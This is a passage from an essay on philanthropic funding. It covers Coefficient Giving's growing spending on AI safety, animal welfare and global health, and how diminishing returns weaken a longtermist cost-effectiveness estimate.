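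The update gives two main reasons, neither of which mentions future generations. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donations may be coming, so organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use the money well. Rosenfeld (2026), the funder's deputy director for global catastrophic risks, makes a similar case to his friends and family in *A personal letter on transformative AI*. He thinks AI could transform the world in the coming years, with results ranging from unprecedented flourishing to the death or disempowerment of everyone, though he acknowledges that this is a minority view. People at the organisation may also care about the distant future, but readers can accept their public reasons without sharing that concern.

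Besides funding AI safety, Coefficient Giving is increasing its grants for farm animal welfare and global health. GiveWell reports that Coefficient's board set aside money in 2026 for the health programmes GiveWell recommends. Some of Coefficient's spending addresses both AI and health. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call for $10–30 million of work on how AI will affect health and well-being, particularly in poorer countries. A funder that is unsure which moral view is right has a good reason to spread its money like this, since it doesn't need to measure benefits to farm animals, children with malaria and the far future in a single unit.

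The rapid growth weakens one premise of the example programme. When Greaves and MacAskill estimated what $1 billion would achieve, the only major foundation in the field was spending less than $30 million a year. If returns are logarithmic and these foundation budgets represent the whole field, raising yearly spending from $1 billion to $2 billion achieves about a fifth as much as raising it from $30 million to $1.03 billion. With a fifth of its assumed effect, the programme would still save 200 million lives in expectation if all future lives count equally. But if later risk stays at 20% a century, it would save about 97,000, and the nets would be the better choice.

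Coefficient Giving says it keeps finding projects worth funding and that the main limit on its impact is its staff's time. If so, returns may have fallen less than this, and an experienced person who can judge or start projects may now be worth more to the field than another large donation. It has also sped up its decisions, so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Moving this fast makes sense if transformative AI is two years away, but it leaves less time to find out whether a project might do harm.
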